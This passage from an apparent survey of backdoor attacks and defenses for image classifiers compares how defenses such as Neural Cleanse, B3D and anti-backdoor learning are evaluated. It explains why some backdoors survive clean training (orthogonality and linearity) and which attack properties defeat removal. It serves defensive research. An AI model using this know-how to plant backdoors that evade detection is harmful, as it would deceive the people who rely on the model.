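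The mistakes may have a simpler cause. A clean-label attack poisons only the target class, which on CIFAR-10 is exactly 10% of the data. At a 10% poisoning rate, the attacker has altered every image in that class, so the model trains on no clean examples of it. If the model failed on most clean images of that class and on few others, its accuracy would be close to 90%. The comparison would then be between an attack that leaves half of the target class clean and one that leaves none. The result might not apply to dirty-label attacks, which leave the clean images of the target class in place.

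Anti-backdoor learning was even more sensitive to this change. At a 5% poisoning rate, none of the 500 images it isolated was poisoned, so it unlearned only clean images and the backdoor survived. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned. Testing only at 5% would have suggested that the defense fails against this attack, while testing only at 10% would have suggested that it isolates only poisoned images.

### Fourteen attacks against twelve defenses

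Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested 12 defenses against 14 attacks in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, and rated each defense as working or failing against each attack. Every defense worked against BadNets but failed against at least one other attack. All the model detectors failed against SIG, an attack that spreads a fence-like pattern over the whole image, while the other defenses worked against it.

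The table helps readers find attacks that a defense can't handle, but counting dots wouldn't rank the defenses fairly. The table mixes methods that detect a backdoored model, methods that repair one, and methods that find triggered or poisoned inputs, so a dot can mean that the user gets a warning from a detector or a working model from a repair method. The test conditions also vary, because some dots come from earlier papers and others from the researchers' own experiments.

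The threat model also doesn't fit every defense in the table. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training and hands over a finished model, but the table includes activation clustering and spectral signatures, which need the training set.

The researchers' explanation for the failures is more helpful than the count. They treat backdoor training as two tasks, because a network learns the trigger within about ten passes through the data and the ordinary classes more slowly. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights once the network has learned the backdoor, and $\theta_c$ the weights after it has learned the clean task as well. For a triggered image $x_b$, the network's output after the second stage is approximately

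$$f(x_b,\theta_c) \approx f(x_b,\theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b)^{\top}(\theta_c-\theta_b).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ shows which weight changes would affect the output for this image. If training on clean images moves the weights at right angles to that gradient, the last term is zero and the backdoor stays as it was. Zhang and colleagues call this property orthogonality. In practice, they accept angles of about 70 degrees as close enough, so the last term shrinks but doesn't vanish.

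Their other property, linearity, describes how directly the trigger leads to the target class. When linearity is high, one flat boundary in the network's decision space separates triggered inputs from clean ones. The defenses they tested were particularly weak against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. For instance, changing how the attacker labels the poisoned images lowered the orthogonality of patch attacks and made them harder for NAD to remove.

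Researchers can use orthogonality and linearity to choose attacks. Ten different patches that are high in both may test a defense in much the same way, while three attacks that differ in these properties could expose more weaknesses. Abad and colleagues similarly recommend choosing attacks that are hard to notice in different places, such as the pixels, the representations or the weights.

### A procedure for comparing results

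Benchmarks can supply matching attacks and networks, but the reader has to match the defenders. We suggest four steps:

1. **Write out each defender setting.** Use the seven items: time of action, training data, model access, clean data, prior knowledge, other resources and aim. Include how the researchers chose the defense's settings, since tuning by attack success rate gives the defender knowledge of the attack.
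2. **Compare only settings that match or that can be ordered.** If one defender has everything the other has, a comparison can show what the extra resources are worth. If each has something the other lacks, the scores can't show which method is better.
3. **Change one assumption at a time.** Keep the attack, network and poisoning rate fixed, and vary, for example, only the number of clean images. Repeat each test, because a single run can mislead.
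4. **Convert the scores to a common outcome.** Two useful outcomes are the number of attacks that succeed and the harm done when there is no backdoor.

We can try this on Neural Cleanse and B3D, which search for triggers, and on anti-backdoor learning, which isolates a few training images and makes the network unlearn them.

| Item | Neural Cleanse | B3D | Anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|
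| Time of action | After training | After training | During training |
| Training data | None | None | All of it, including the poisoned samples |
| Model access | White-box | Query access with scores | Full, because the defender trains the model |
| Clean data | Yes | Yes, or synthetic images | None |
| Prior knowledge | A small, fixed trigger and few target classes | The same | A trigger that is easy to learn, and enough poisoned samples to isolate |
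| Other resources | Computing power for one search per class | A very large number of queries | Computing power for training |
| Aim | Detect a backdoor | Detect a backdoor | Train a model without a backdoor |

If both defenders have the same clean images and enough computing power, the downloader's setting gives the defender more options than the customer's, because the downloader can use either Neural Cleanse or B3D and the customer can use only B3D. Dong and colleagues tested both methods on the same CIFAR-10 networks, and B3D did slightly better. This doesn't make having only query access an advantage, but a downloader might do well to run B3D too.

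Anti-backdoor learning can't be ranked against either of them because its defender has the poisoned data but no clean images, while their defenders have clean images but no poisoned data.

If the defender refuses every flagged model and every planted backdoor works 100% of the time, a detector's miss rate equals the average attack success rate. In Dong and colleagues' test, Neural Cleanse missed 2 of the 150 backdoored networks, which would give an average attack success rate of 1.3%. B3D missed 3, which would give 2.0%. Anti-backdoor learning left an attack success rate of 3.0% in its developers' BadNets test.

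| Outcome | Neural Cleanse | B3D | Anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks out of 100, if there is a backdoor | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Harm if there is no backdoor | 16% of good models refused | 4% of good models refused | Accuracy falls by 0.7 points in one test and 20.8 in another |
| What the defender has at the end | A verdict | A verdict | A trained model |

The figures in the first row can't be used to rank the defenses. With 150 networks, the true miss rates could be as high as about 5% for Neural Cleanse and 6% for B3D, and the figure for anti-backdoor learning comes from different networks with a different poisoning rate. The averages also describe different risks. With Neural Cleanse, the defender would reject 148 of the 150 backdoored models, and the attack would work every time on the other two. With anti-backdoor learning, a network keeps a weak backdoor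 that works about 3% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying would eventually succeed against that network, while most users of Neural Cleanse would be safe from any number of attempts.

In the second row, the choice depends on the user's situation. Refusing 16% of good models does little harm if replacements are easy to find, but a great deal if only one model is suitable. The two tests of anti-backdoor learning on clean data disagree so strongly that the trainer should first try the method on a trusted dataset of the same kind, if one is available.

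Li, Koren and colleagues have already done part of the experiment that step 3 calls for. In their work on anti-backdoor learning, they also tried unlearning with 500 clean images and a trigger reconstructed by Neural Cleanse. This reduced the BadNets attack success rate to 0.1%, compared with 3.0% when they used isolated training images.

A direct test would use the same backdoored network and unlearning step in two runs, one with 500 isolated training images and the other with 500 clean images carrying the reconstructed trigger, and repeat both with several random starts. Isolation failed on Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack at 5%, where none of the 500 isolated images was poisoned. Repeating the comparison on that attack would show whether a trainer gains more from clean images when isolation fails. Replacing the patch with an input-specific trigger would test the opposite case,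 where reconstruction is likely to fail and the isolated images may be the only ones with a working trigger.
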